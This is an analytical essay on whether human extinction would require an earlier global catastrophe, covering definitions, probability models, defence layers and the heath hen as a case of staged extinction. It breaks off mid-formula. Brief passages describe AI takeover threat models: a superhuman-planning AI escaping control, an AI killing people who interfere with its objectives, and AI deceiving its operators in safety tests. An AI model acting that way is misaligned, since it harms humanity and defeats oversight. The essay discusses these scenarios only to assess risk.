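# Would human extinction need an earlier technological catastrophe?

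## The claim that extinction would need an earlier catastrophe

Nothing in recorded history has come close to causing human extinction, and many of the disasters people fear most, including nuclear war and pandemics, seem far more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. Some researchers therefore expect that if humanity died out, it would do so in stages. One catastrophe would leave the survivors fewer and weaker, and something else would later kill them. How plausible this is depends partly on exactly what is being claimed.

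A global catastrophe does severe damage worldwide but leaves survivors, and the threshold for "severe" is a matter of convention. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1% and 5% of humanity, so it meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

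In a civilisational collapse, the institutions, industry and trade that support most of the present population stop working. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* treats recurrent collapse as a separate family of futures from extinction. Humanity could also be disempowered, losing meaningful control over its future, for instance to AI systems, without mass death. The term "existential risk" covers some of these outcomes as well as extinction, because *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applies it to threats that could cause extinction or destroy the potential of intelligent life that began on Earth. An estimate of existential risk can therefore include outcomes in which people survive.

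### Why killing most people is so different from killing everyone

A disaster that killed 99% of a world population of eight billion would leave 80 million people alive, roughly the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Robin Hanson (2007) assumed for the sake of analysis that humanity survives if one hundred people remain fairly close to one another, since groups of about seventy seem to have colonised Polynesia and the New World. On that assumption, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in 80 million, or leave the survivors so scattered that no hundred of them could find each other. Hanson also mentions estimates that a sexual species needs about ten thousand members, in which case a disaster would still have to kill all but about one person in 800,000.

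Geography makes this harder still. ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone in every environment people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Some groups already live in near isolation, on remote islands or at Antarctic stations. Stored food would sustain others through the first months, and after that people could change what they eat. Baum and Tonn (2015) collected several papers on such measures in *Confronting future catastrophic threats to humanity*. In one, David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued that food from trees, other biomass or fossil fuels might feed humanity if agriculture failed worldwide. In another, Nick Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would be worth their cost compared with other precautions.

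A large population protects the species only if people's fates differ, though. Hanson considers the simplest case where they don't, in which a person's death depends almost entirely on the disaster's severity and hardly at all on who or where the person is. Deaths then rise with severity until they reach the whole population, and a disaster leaves either a large part of humanity alive or nobody. If people vary a lot in their resistance, increasing severity instead leaves fewer and fewer survivors, and building sanctuaries for them may be worthwhile.

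The argument from dispersal therefore depends on how much a threat's effects vary from place to place. Living on an island helps against a virus that travels with people. It helps much less against something that alters the climate or the air everywhere, and perhaps not at all against an actor, human or machine, that seeks out every survivor. This last danger, called agency risk, is the main reason to treat AI separately from asteroids and influenza.

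### Three versions of the claim

Let E be extinction and C an earlier global catastrophe with a separate cause. The strict version of the claim is that no single catastrophe could wipe out an undamaged humanity, so P(E | no C) = 0. One credible counterexample would refute this version.

The strict version has no clear defender in this literature. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, comes nearest, judging that "Almost no single event, except a sudden burst of the planet" seems able to finish the species, but this wording still allows exceptions. ÓhÉigeartaigh rejects the strict version outright because some possible catastrophes are too large for humans to avoid or defend against at present. One candidate is an asteroid like the ten-kilometre object that struck 66 million years ago. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks humanity might survive such an impact but that the risk of extinction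 would be high, while other scholars expect some populations to live through it. Impacts of that size are extremely rare, but the strict version excludes even rare exceptions.

The typical version of the claim is that most of the probability of extinction comes from scenarios with an earlier catastrophe, or P(C | E) > 1/2. Extinction in a single blow can still be possible on this view, as long as it accounts for less than half of that probability.

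The contributory version is the weaker claim that an earlier catastrophe raises the danger from whatever comes later. It doesn't imply the typical version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a global catastrophe this century is 20%, and that the chance of extinction is 2% if one happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. The catastrophe quadruples the danger, but only half of the total extinction risk follows a catastrophe, because each case contributes 0.4 percentage points (0.2 × 2% and 0.8 × 0.5%). If the chance of extinction without an earlier catastrophe were slightly higher, the typical version would be false and the contributory version would still be true.

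The contributory version of the claim is true only if earlier damage would make the same later threat deadlier. A correlation between catastrophes and extinctions wouldn't establish this either, because a world prone to war might have more of both without the catastrophes helping to cause the extinctions.

That is still enough to conflict with a once-influential view. GiveWell (2015), the charity evaluator, associated this view with the Future of Humanity Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and some effective altruists. It holds that humanity would eventually recover from any catastrophe short of extinction, and that its long-term prospects would be relatively unchanged. If survivors spend a long time in greater danger, the claim about long-term prospects is wrong, even if most of them do recover.

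The risk of extinction after a catastrophe depends partly on how long humanity takes to recover, since it is more vulnerable during that time. Hanson guessed that a hundred survivors, once they could share innovations and grow as early farmers did, would return to present levels of population and productivity within twenty thousand years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate, based on the survival record of the genus *Homo*, that natural threats carry less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of extinction per year. Over twenty thousand years, that comes to at most about 2.3%. This calculation is crude and probably understates the risk to a band of one hundred, who would be far easier to wipe out than the populations behind the estimate. Still, it suggests that extinction in stages would need either a very small group of survivors or a later threat much more frequent than natural threats have been.

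### What makes it two catastrophes

The claim is trivially true if the earlier catastrophe can be part of the extinction itself. Eight billion people would not all die in the same second, so a tenth of humanity would die before the rest. Under the Global Challenges Foundation's threshold, those deaths would already be a global catastrophe. A virus that killed everyone over ten months would fit the claim in this sense, and so would almost any other cause of extinction.

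The claim is informative about the world only if a precipitating catastrophe leaves humanity alive but weaker, and a causally distinct later threat kills the survivors. Two counterfactual tests help to tell these events apart. If the survivors would have died out even without the later threat, the first catastrophe caused the extinction slowly. If the later threat would have killed everyone even in an undamaged population, the first catastrophe was unnecessary.

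Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block sunlight for years, ruin harvests and starve people far from any explosion. The war and these delayed effects count as one catastrophe. If survivors recover a little and an unrelated pandemic then kills them, that counts as two catastrophes, provided that the same pandemic would have spared some people in an intact world.

Social collapse is harder to classify. Hanson compares it to a fall on the stairs, where the first slip is dangerous mostly because it causes a second and then a tumble down dozens of steps. He separates the deaths that a disruption causes directly from those that follow because society stops functioning, and suspects that the latter make up a larger share in larger disasters. He counts both in the toll of the same disaster, which seems right here too. Collapse is how a catastrophe weakens people or continues to kill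 them, and it becomes part of a staged extinction only when a separate threat kills people whom the collapse left vulnerable.

A hostile actor that wrecks power grids to make people easier to hunt down is harder to classify, because there is one cause but the plan has two steps. The second counterfactual question is the relevant one for the typical version. If the actor could have killed everyone without attacking the grid first, the attack was a convenience and the case counts as a one-blow extinction.

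### Two senses of "technological"

"Technological catastrophe" can mean a catastrophe that technology causes or one that destroys the technology people depend on. Nuclear war is both. An engineered pandemic fits the first meaning but might leave every machine intact, although there might be too few people to run them. A large asteroid impact would not be caused by technology, but it could end electricity and long-distance trade.

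The two senses matter for different reasons. If technology tends to cause the first catastrophe, prevention should begin with weapons, laboratories and AI developers. But the weakness that follows comes mainly from lost technology, whatever destroyed it. Hanson lists specialised systems that modern production needs, including electricity, water, food, heat, transport and medicine, and argues that a long failure of any one can bring down the rest. Regions specialise too, so damage in one place can do disproportionate harm elsewhere. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a planet weakened by nuclear war, which might not be able to gather the resources to divert an asteroid.

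Losing technology also removes some dangers. Survivors can't engineer a virus without laboratories or train an AI system without chip factories. The later threat has to be natural, left over from before the collapse, or created by survivors who kept or rebuilt dangerous technology while their defences were still poor. This complicates any argument that assumes the first catastrophe is as destructive as possible, because a very deep collapse makes people more fragile but also removes the most potent threats to them.

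### Where the idea comes from

In 2009 the journal *Futures* devoted a special issue to human extinction. *Bibliography* (Baum, 2011) lists twelve pieces from it, including a review of past mass extinctions, a framework for writing extinction scenarios and a survey of public beliefs. In *Are we doomed?* (2009), the issue's editors, Tonn and MacGregor, thought that killing off the last of humanity would be difficult but that several risks might combine in unlikely ways to do so.

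Several contributors described such combinations. Goux-Baudiment spread a set of events, some connected and some independent, over 150 years, and assumed no inventions or radical breaks unknown at the time. Carpenter and Bishop (2009), in *The seventh mass extinction*, went from global warming and resource wars to the release of engineered organisms and then to an impact from space, all by about 2080. The editors' scenario, *A singular chain of events*, includes the loss of humanity's technological base. The contributors didn't all agree about chains, though. Morgan (2009), in *World on fire*, described one scenario based on nuclear weapons and another based on runaway climate change, and called extinction only a possibility. Coates (2009), in *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, considered geophysical and celestial events and proposed a scale of devastation based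 on deaths.

These papers made staged extinction easier to picture but did little to show that it was likely. Carpenter and Bishop's story, for example, ends with an asteroid impact. ÓhÉigeartaigh puts the chance of an asteroid more than a kilometre wide striking in the coming century at about 1 in 120,000. If the story needs one that large, its ending is very improbable, however believable the earlier events are.

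ÓhÉigeartaigh's review, published sixteen years after the special issue, examines each cause in turn. He considers a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the primary cause of extinction and knows of no credible work that describes a plausible pathway, though disease could contribute alongside other factors. He thinks the most plausible way for engineered pathogens to cause extinction may also be in combination with other factors. Nuclear war appears unlikely to kill everyone directly but would severely weaken the world's ability to respond to other threats. Several authors also consider the direct risk from climate change very low, while others complain that hardly anyone has studied the worst cases.

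All of this supports the contributory version and, for disease, leans towards the typical one. AI is an exception. ÓhÉigeartaigh says the scenario most directly linked to human extinction is loss of control over an AI system with superhuman planning ability, which might, for example, alter the environment on a large scale without regard for human survival. That scenario needs no earlier catastrophe. He adds that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely, so the case for the typical version depends largely on how much of the total risk one assigns to AI. He also thinks that even several threats together would be very unlikely to cause extinction.

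### What the evidence can test

No single kind of evidence bears on all three versions of the claim. Estimates of how many people would survive a given disaster bear most directly on the strict version, because they concern the effects of a single event, but researchers can only make them where they understand the physical or biological mechanism. Feasibility studies, such as the one the research organisation RAND did on AI, look for a way to kill everyone. Failing to find one lowers the probability that a single event could cause extinction, without ruling it out. Safety tests and incidents involving AI systems are less direct evidence. They can show whether a system will deceive its operators or attack a computer network, but it takes many more steps of inference to get from there to the death of eight billion people.

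Evidence from extinct species is relevant to the contributory version of the claim. Biologists can often see several pressures acting on a population at once and ask whether the damage from one made another deadlier. Past human disasters show how societies recover or fail to. But ÓhÉigeartaigh says of his whole field that humans are quite different from other species and that there is no comparable extinction to learn from. Writing out a scenario can reveal a missing step in a chain of events, but not how often such a chain would occur.

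The typical version of the claim depends on probabilities. Models can show which probabilities would make it true, for instance by dividing humanity's protection into prevention, response and resilience, but someone still has to estimate them. Forecasters often estimate the probabilities of both catastrophe and extinction. Dividing the extinction probability by the catastrophe probability gives the chance that everyone dies given that a global catastrophe has occurred. But if the forecasters' definition of catastrophe includes events that go on to kill everyone, an extinction caused by a single event counts in both numbers, and the ratio can't separate it from one in which a later threat kills the survivors of an earlier catastrophe.

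## Probability models of extinction in stages

Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can estimate its probability from past frequency. Researchers can instead break the process into steps and estimate the probability of each. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) chose steps that match the points where people could still stop the process.

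### Three layers of defence

Their three layers are prevention, response and resilience. Prevention reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Response reduces the chance that a catastrophe becomes global, and includes advance preparations to limit damage as well as emergency relief. Resilience reduces the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction, and depends largely on humanity's dispersal and stored food.

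For a particular risk R over a chosen period, such as the years to 2100, the probability of extinction is

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the particular risk R gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe. Next, g is the probability that R gets past response and causes a global catastrophe, given that it has caused a catastrophe. Finally, e is the probability that R gets past resilience and causes extinction, given that it has caused a global catastrophe.

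For an engineered virus with invented values of 10% for c, 20% for g and 1% for e, the chance of extinction, p, is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.02%. Halving any one factor halves p to 0.01%. But a cut of a given number of percentage points lowers p more when the factor is smaller. Cutting c by half a percentage point lowers p by a twentieth, while cutting e by the same amount halves it.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that anyone spending money on a risk should ask which factor the money could halve the most times. A factor near 100% is usually a poor choice. A large asteroid impact would have global effects almost at once, so g is close to 100% and spending on response would achieve little. The money would be better spent on deflecting asteroids, which lowers c, or securing food supplies, which lowers e. Because the cheapest improvements to each layer eventually run out, a large enough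 budget should usually be split across all three layers.

### How a catastrophe could reach everyone

If dispersal protects people as well as it seems to, e should be small for most risks. Its size depends on how a risk could kill the last survivors, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish five ways this could happen.

Some risks would kill everyone directly. A ubiquity risk is present everywhere that people are or could plausibly be, such as a gamma-ray burst striking the whole planet or a toxin spread through the atmosphere. A vector risk, such as a virus, travels with people. To kill everyone, a virus would have to be very deadly, incubate long enough to spread everywhere, and still reach submarine crews, people in shelters and isolated peoples. Agency risk comes from an actor trying to reach everybody, and is especially hard to survive because the actor can anticipate and respond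 to people's plans. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out the possibility that something else would reach everyone by luck because they consider it too unlikely.

Other risks would leave survivors who would eventually die out. A habitat risk damages the environment. For instance, dust from an asteroid impact might stop people growing food for many years, or some environmental change might push births below replacement. A capability risk permanently removes an important ability of society, such as adapting to new circumstances, and might take hundreds or thousands of years to end in extinction.

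The boundary between direct and indirect risks is blurred. A disaster that killed 99.9999% of eight billion people would leave 8,000 alive. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues class this as an indirect risk, because extinction would follow only if the survivors failed to recover. But such a disaster would need a way to reach nearly everyone, so the analysis of direct risks applies to it too.

Staged extinction fits most naturally under capability risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with two nuclear wars. In the first, a faulty warning system causes a nuclear power to launch its weapons, and the resulting nuclear winter kills everyone. This is a habitat risk and a single catastrophe. The second war leads to a staged extinction by the counterfactual tests. It starts as a conventional war and escalates to nuclear weapons, but some people survive. They never recover from the destruction,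 and eventually a different catastrophe, which an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided, kills them all.

An AI system that learned unexpectedly fast and killed people to stop them interfering with its objectives would be an agency risk, and the framework's account of this risk includes no earlier catastrophe. Four of the five classes can end in extinction without a separate later threat. This count doesn't measure how probable each class is, but the framework clearly doesn't assume that extinction needs two catastrophes.

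### A global catastrophe as a risk factor

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do allow for an earlier catastrophe as a risk factor, their term for anything that weakens humanity's defences against many threats, whether or not it could cause extinction itself. A global catastrophe is one important type. They argue that two catastrophes in short succession might kill everyone when neither alone would have.

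Their analogy is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert, and the resulting congestion meant that they could no longer use separate routes for taxiing and take-off, a safety measure that would normally have prevented the collision.

The example shows that one event can make another possible, as the contributory version requires. It can't show how often this happens to whole civilisations. The attack was also less disastrous than the collision, which counts against the idea that the earlier event must itself be a catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention regional wars that hinder international cooperation, and a gradual increase in specialisation and global interdependence. Either could leave humanity more fragile before any global catastrophe had occurred. If a later threat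 caused extinction only because of this fragility, that would still be a counterexample to the strict version.

### Extinction with and without an earlier catastrophe

The formula p = c × g × e follows one risk at a time. To compare extinctions that follow a catastrophe with those that don't, one needs a different division of the total. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, provide one:

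P(E) = P(C)(1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

In their paper, C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part, and E is a permanent endpoint, meaning extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three, given that C occurs. The catastrophe term, P(C)(1 − Q), is the probability that C occurs and humanity reaches an endpoint. The no-catastrophe term, P(E and not C), is the probability that humanity reaches an endpoint without C.

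Their E is too broad for a question about extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe has a 10% chance of occurring and would lead to irreversible collapse in 12% of cases and to extinction in 1%. The catastrophe term is then 1.3%, but extinction accounts for only 0.1 percentage points of it. The no-catastrophe term is misleading too, because it includes a gradual loss of control that need not kill anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki define a separate quantity for avoiding extinction alone. From here on, Q refers to that quantity, E means only extinction, and C covers global catastrophes of every kind.

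Sienicki and Sienicki allow an endpoint to arrive during the catastrophe itself, so their catastrophe term could include a virus that killed everyone. Here C is also restricted to precipitating catastrophes, so a separate later threat has to kill the survivors.

With these definitions, the strict version of the claim is that P(E and not C) = 0. The typical version is that the catastrophe term is the larger of the two. The equation follows from the rules of probability whatever the numbers are, so it can't show whether either version is true. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, it also doesn't show that the catastrophe helped to cause the extinction. If a gamma-ray burst killed everyone fifty years after a nuclear war, the extinction would count in the catastrophe term, even though the burst would have killed everyone if there had been no war.

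Some models treat extinction as the result of a single event. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) includes a calculation about engineered diseases in which each year of a dangerous future period has one probability of a pandemic that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and a separate probability of extinction. This relies on the simplifying assumption that a smaller pandemic doesn't make later extinction more likely.

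Hanson's model of single disasters shows how uncertain the no-catastrophe term is. He started from the observed distribution of war deaths, in which the chance of a war with severity above s is roughly proportional to s raised to the power −0.41, so large wars are rarer than small ones but not rare enough to ignore. He then extrapolated this distribution to events severe enough to kill everyone.

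If a person's survival depends almost entirely on the severity of the disaster, the extrapolation gives about a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an event that destroys humanity. If people's ability to resist varies a lot, the annual chance of killing everyone falls below 1 in 3 million, and the chance of leaving fewer than the assumed minimum of one hundred people is about 1 in 500,000. Over a century, the risk is about 10% under the first assumption and, counting any fall below that minimum, about 0.02% under the second.

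Neither figure is a forecast, since no war in the data killed most of humanity and Hanson calls his own analysis very crude. But the figures differ by a factor of about 500 because of an assumption about how survival varies between people, and that assumption can't be checked against the record of past wars. Showing that the no-catastrophe term is zero would require some other argument.

### A two-event example

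The catastrophe term is easier to understand with numbers, though these are illustrative and don't come from any estimate. Suppose that precipitating catastrophes arrive at random at a rate of 0.1% a year and that humanity takes 100 years to recover from one. A separate threat arrives at a rate of 0.05% a year and would kill everyone only if it struck a weakened world.

If an event has a constant yearly rate r, the chance that it happens at least once in t years is 1 − exp(−rt). The chance of a precipitating catastrophe in a given century is therefore 1 − exp(−0.1), or about 9.5%. The chance that the later threat arrives during the 100-year recovery period is 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 4.9%. Multiplying the two gives the chance of both, about 0.46%, or roughly one century in 215.

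If the earlier catastrophe also makes the later threat ten times as frequent, the threat has about a 39% chance of arriving during recovery, and the joint probability rises to about 3.7%. This could happen if desperate governments take more risks with weapons.

These figures are the chance that a sequence ending in extinction starts within a given century, even if it finishes later. If the extinction must also happen within that century, the figures fall to about 0.24% and 2.1%, because a catastrophe in year 80, for example, leaves only twenty years for the later threat to arrive.

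An earlier catastrophe can make a later threat lethal, and it can also make that threat more frequent. In the example, the 0.46% case includes only the first effect, and the 3.7% case includes both. The contributory version is true in either case. The strict version is too, but only because the example contains no threat that could kill an intact humanity. Using the example as evidence that no such threat exists would therefore be circular.

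The typical version depends on how the risk of staged extinction compares with the risk of extinction in a single blow. In the basic example, staged extinction accounts for less than half of the total if the single-blow risk is above 0.46% a century. With the tenfold increase, the threshold is 3.7%. Hanson's higher figure of about 10% would make the typical version false in both cases, and his lower figure of about 0.02% would make it true in both. So people who agree about everything that happens after a catastrophe could still disagree about whether extinction would probably come in stages, because they disagree about the risk from single events.

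### How much the assumptions matter

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and keeps the chance of a precipitating catastrophe at 9.5% per century.

| Change to the example | Chance that the later threat arrives during recovery | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.46% |
| Later threat ten times as frequent | 39% | 3.7% |
| Later threat one-tenth as frequent | 0.5% | 0.05% |
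| Recovery takes 10 years | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Recovery takes 1,000 years | 39% | 3.7% |
| Recovery takes 20,000 years and only natural threats remain | 2.3% | 0.22% |

The basic calculation treats the precipitating catastrophe and the later threat as independent. It assumes that the catastrophe doesn't change how often the threat arrives, and that nothing else makes the two more likely to occur together. The tenfold case drops the first assumption, but the second can fail even if the first holds. Suppose that one century in ten begins a long period of hostility between great powers. In such a period, a precipitating catastrophe has a 50% chance of occurring, and the later threat has a 30% chance of arriving during recovery. In calmer times, the chances are 5% and 2.1%. Averaged over all centuries, they are still about 9.5% and 4.9%, but the probability of both is about 1.6%, more than three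 times the basic result.

In this version, the later threat would follow about 17% of catastrophes instead of 4.9%, even though the catastrophes don't cause it. Preventing the catastrophe would still prevent the extinction, since the later threat is assumed to be harmless to an intact world, but it wouldn't make the later threat rarer.

Real estimates of such links are scarce. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists interacting risks as one of three reasons researchers struggle to assign robust probabilities to extinction. He also reports Seth Baum's warning that the estimate of natural extinction risk based on the genus *Homo* doesn't account for how natural threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation.

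**The length of recovery.** When the later threat's rate is constant, the chance that it arrives during recovery depends only on the rate multiplied by the length of recovery, so a thousand-year recovery has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the rate. Hanson guesses that a band of one hundred survivors could take up to twenty thousand years to recover. Over twenty thousand years, a threat with a rate of 0.05% a year would be almost certain to arrive. The joint probability would then be about 9.5%, the same as the chance of a precipitating catastrophe.

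But such a deep collapse would also remove most technological threats for much of that time. The last row of the table therefore uses the upper estimate for natural threats, 1 in 870,000 per year. The joint probability falls to 0.22%, less than half the result for a hundred-year recovery in which technological threats remain. Even allowing for the extra fragility of such a small group, the most dangerous collapse may be a moderate one, in which people keep powerful technology but lose the institutions that control it.

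A sudden end to the recovery period is unrealistic as well. If vulnerability instead declined steadily to zero over the hundred years, the average danger would be half as great and the joint probability would be about 0.24%. Humanity might also never recover. Any constant rate above zero would then make extinction certain eventually, and removing one later threat would only delay it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call the likelihood of never recovering an open and important question.

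A catastrophe can also make a later threat rarer or less deadly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that travel restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment, but could also hinder malicious groups or help people survive an actor that was hunting them. They leave such interactions out of their formula. A collapse that ended air travel would also slow a later virus. If the later threat became one-tenth as frequent, the joint probability would fall to about 0.05%.

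Efforts to prevent catastrophes can create similar links. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, give the example of nuclear power, which reduces the risk from climate change but increases the risk from nuclear weapons. Anyone using the two-event model to judge a policy therefore can't assume that lowering one rate leaves the other unchanged.

In some cases, these effects could make even the contributory version false. Suppose an intact civilisation faces a new technology with a 0.2% yearly chance of killing everyone in a single blow, and a collapse would halt this technology for a hundred years. The chance of extinction over those years would be about 18% without the collapse and 4.9% with it. The collapse would be a terrible way to delay the danger, which would return if survivors rebuilt the technology. Whether an earlier catastrophe raises or lowers the total risk depends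 partly on how dangerous the undamaged world was.

### Why multiplying stages doesn't show that extinction needs separate events

The formula p = c × g × e doesn't support staged extinction, because its three factors all describe the same risk. A single engineered virus could get past prevention by escaping from a laboratory, past response by spreading around the world, and past resilience by killing everyone. Extinction requires all three factors, so a catastrophe must become global before it can kill everyone, but the formula doesn't require a second catastrophe.

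The number of stages is also partly up to the modeller, who could split the spread of the virus into ten steps, from the first infected worker to the last island, without changing its overall chance of success. Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A virus that gets through the first step may be unusually contagious, which makes the remaining steps more likely. With a 50% chance at the first step and 90% at each of the other nine, the product is about 19%. Ignoring this dependence and giving every step a 50% chance would produce a misleadingly low figure of about 0.1%.

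The factor e can also include the chance of a second event. For the escalating conventional war, e includes the chance that survivors fail to recover and a different catastrophe then kills them. For the virus, it might include only deaths from infection. Both could have an e of 1%, and readers couldn't tell from the value alone which extinction came in stages.

Averages over several risks can be equally misleading. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear war has a 25% chance of causing a global catastrophe this century, and that one in 10,000 of those catastrophes would kill everyone directly. A hostile AI system has a 0.9% chance of causing a global catastrophe, but half of those catastrophes would kill everyone. If the two risks don't overlap, the chance of a global catastrophe is 25.9% and the chance of extinction is about 0.45%. Humanity would survive more than 98% of global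 catastrophes, yet almost all the extinction risk would come from the AI system acting alone, and none of it would depend on an earlier catastrophe.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a related problem. Preventing catastrophes from which humanity would recover can lower Q, the chance of avoiding extinction after a catastrophe, even as the total risk falls. In their example, halving the chance of nuclear war would make humanity slightly safer but raise the probability of extinction after a catastrophe from about 1.7% to 3.4%, because a larger share of the remaining catastrophes would kill everyone.

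## What extinct species and past human disasters show

A staged extinction needs a later threat that would kill a damaged population but spare an intact one. Nobody has seen this happen to humanity as a whole, but biologists have recorded something like it in animals, and some human societies have gone through several disasters in quick succession.

### Why widespread species are hard to kill

The palaeontologist David Raup thought that ordinary misfortunes almost never wipe out a widespread species. In *Extinction*, an article for general readers, he noted that fossils come mostly from abundant and widespread species, which lasted about four million years on average. In that time a species would live through many forest fires, hard frosts and epidemics. Each might kill some of its populations, but others would survive elsewhere.

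Raup (1995) argued in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution* that these species must therefore have died out from a shock they didn't normally meet, so natural selection couldn't have prepared them for it. The shock also had to come too fast, and over too large an area, for them to adapt or move away. Even the recent ice age caused few complete extinctions, although large mammals and some birds suffered heavily as it ended. Raup's explanation was that most species could tolerate the changes, migrate or survive in refuges.

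Humans are widespread and have plenty of experience with disease and bad weather, but not with nuclear winter or engineered viruses. People can learn much faster than natural selection works, but that helps only if the shock leaves them time. This argument doesn't require two catastrophes, because a single shock could kill everyone if it were unfamiliar, fast and widespread enough.

Raup's 1991 book, *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?*, described another route to extinction. According to *Extinction*, a review by the Dry Dredgers fossil-collecting club, he used the term "first strike" for an event that shrinks a species' range. The small populations that remain are more likely to die out. His example was the heath hen, a North American grouse. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Clues to Extinction of the Species*, hunting was the first strike and disease the second.

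### The heath hen

At the start of the nineteenth century, tens of thousands of heath hens lived on the east coast of the United States. Older accounts put their range from Maine to Virginia, but Kamm (2015), in *The Life and Death of the Heath Hen*, says the Maine reports may have confused them with another grouse. They were easy to shoot and good to eat. Laws protected them from the 1790s onward, but the penalties were small and towns could vote to suspend the laws. Hunters had eliminated them from Connecticut and mainland Massachusetts by 1850, and by 1870 none remained on the mainland.

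The last substantial population lived on Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, and numbered between 120 and 200 birds in 1890. After a fire swept the island in 1894, a sportsman who had flushed a hundred birds the previous autumn found fewer than five. Rarity also made the birds more valuable to poachers, who could sell a skin for $30 or more when the fine was $20. A survey in 1907 counted 21 birds, although the official estimate was a little under 80.

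The population recovered after the state set up a reserve of 1,600 acres in 1907 or 1908, and by about 1915 the island had some 2,000 heath hens. In May 1916 a gale drove a fire across the breeding grounds. Revive & Restore's *About the Heath Hen* partly blames the reserve's managers, because preventing smaller fires had let fuel build up. The following winter was hard and brought an unusual number of goshawks, which preyed on birds that had lost their cover. By 1917 fewer than 150 were left, and one estimate was below 100.

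Numbers rose again, to more than 400 in 1920, but a poultry disease reached the birds and several cold, wet breeding seasons killed many chicks. Attempts to move some birds to Long Island and breed others in captivity failed, and took breeding birds out of the wild. Nobody saw a brood after 1925. Thirteen birds remained in 1927, eleven of them male. The last was a male nicknamed Booming Ben, who returned to the mating ground each year and displayed alone. He was last seen on 11 March 1932.

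The heath hen case does well on the counterfactual tests for staged extinction. A fire on Martha's Vineyard could not have killed heath hens in New Jersey, so the species would have survived the same fire before the hunting. Hunting alone had not wiped out the population, since 2,000 birds were alive in 1915. Kamm thinks the loss of range doomed the birds more effectively than "a legion of hunters", since chance events would eventually kill a population confined to one island. That is compatible with a staged extinction, because some later misfortune, though very likely, still had to happen for the birds to die out.

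Simberloff (1994), in *The ecology of extinction*, uses the heath hen to argue that extinction normally has many stages unless something like a meteorite or hurricane kills every individual at once. He compares blaming the last stage to listing heart failure on the death certificate of a patient already doomed by cancer. But the heath hen's decline didn't consist of two catastrophes. People hunted the bird for generations without a single catastrophic moment, and no single later event was decisive.

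The heath hen was also only a subspecies of the greater prairie-chicken. The species survived the heath hen's extinction in the East because it had other populations in the Midwest.

### Why small populations are fragile

A population can die out through bad luck even when births usually exceed deaths. *Extinction*, a review of Raup's book in the London Review of Books, explains his comparison of a population to a gambler in a casino. A gambler who starts with little money is likely to lose it all in an ordinary run of bad luck that the casino can absorb.

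In the simplest model, each individual reproduces at an average rate b and dies at a lower rate d, independently of the others. A population that starts with N individuals has a (d/b)^N chance of eventually dying out. If births are 10% more frequent than deaths, a population of ten has about a 39% chance of dying out, and a population of a hundred has less than one chance in 10,000.

These odds are too optimistic because real misfortunes don't strike individuals independently. The fire of 1916 and the winter after it killed more than nine-tenths of the heath hens within about a year. Living in several places protects a population from such events more than being large does. Simberloff gives the example of the Puerto Rican parrot, which had recovered from 13 wild birds in 1975 to about 50, all in one forest. A hurricane hit that forest in 1989 and killed about half of them.

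Inbreeding is more common in small populations, and the offspring of relatives are more likely to inherit the same harmful gene from both parents. Lande (1988), in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation*, notes that large populations that suddenly fall to a few individuals usually become less fertile and less likely to survive. A single outsider can sometimes reverse the damage. Texas Tech University's lecture notes describe a wolf population with high infant mortality that promptly began to grow after one unrelated male arrived in 1990.

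*Low genetic variation in the Heath Hen prior to extinction* (Johnson and Dunn, 2006) compares DNA from 21 museum specimens of heath hens, collected in the 1890s, with DNA from other prairie-chickens. It uses one stretch of mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring. Two heath hens had about a 36% chance of carrying different versions of this stretch, compared with 84% or more in the main comparison groups. Genetic variation was already low thirty years before the species died out. This may have contributed to the extinction, but the population still grew to 2,000 in the meantime.

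Lande argues that chance births and deaths and environmental misfortunes usually threaten small populations sooner than genetic problems do. The decline of the regent honeyeater, an Australian bird, is consistent with this. Its numbers have fallen by more than 99%, but *Time-lagged genomic erosion and future environmental risks in a bird* reports that the species has lost only 9% of its genetic diversity so far.

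**Allee effects.** When a population becomes sparse, low density itself can reduce reproduction or survival. Animals may fail to find mates, or may be too few to defend themselves or raise their young together. Biologists call this an Allee effect. If it is strong enough, there is a threshold below which the population shrinks even in good conditions. A common model writes the growth rate per individual as

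r × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

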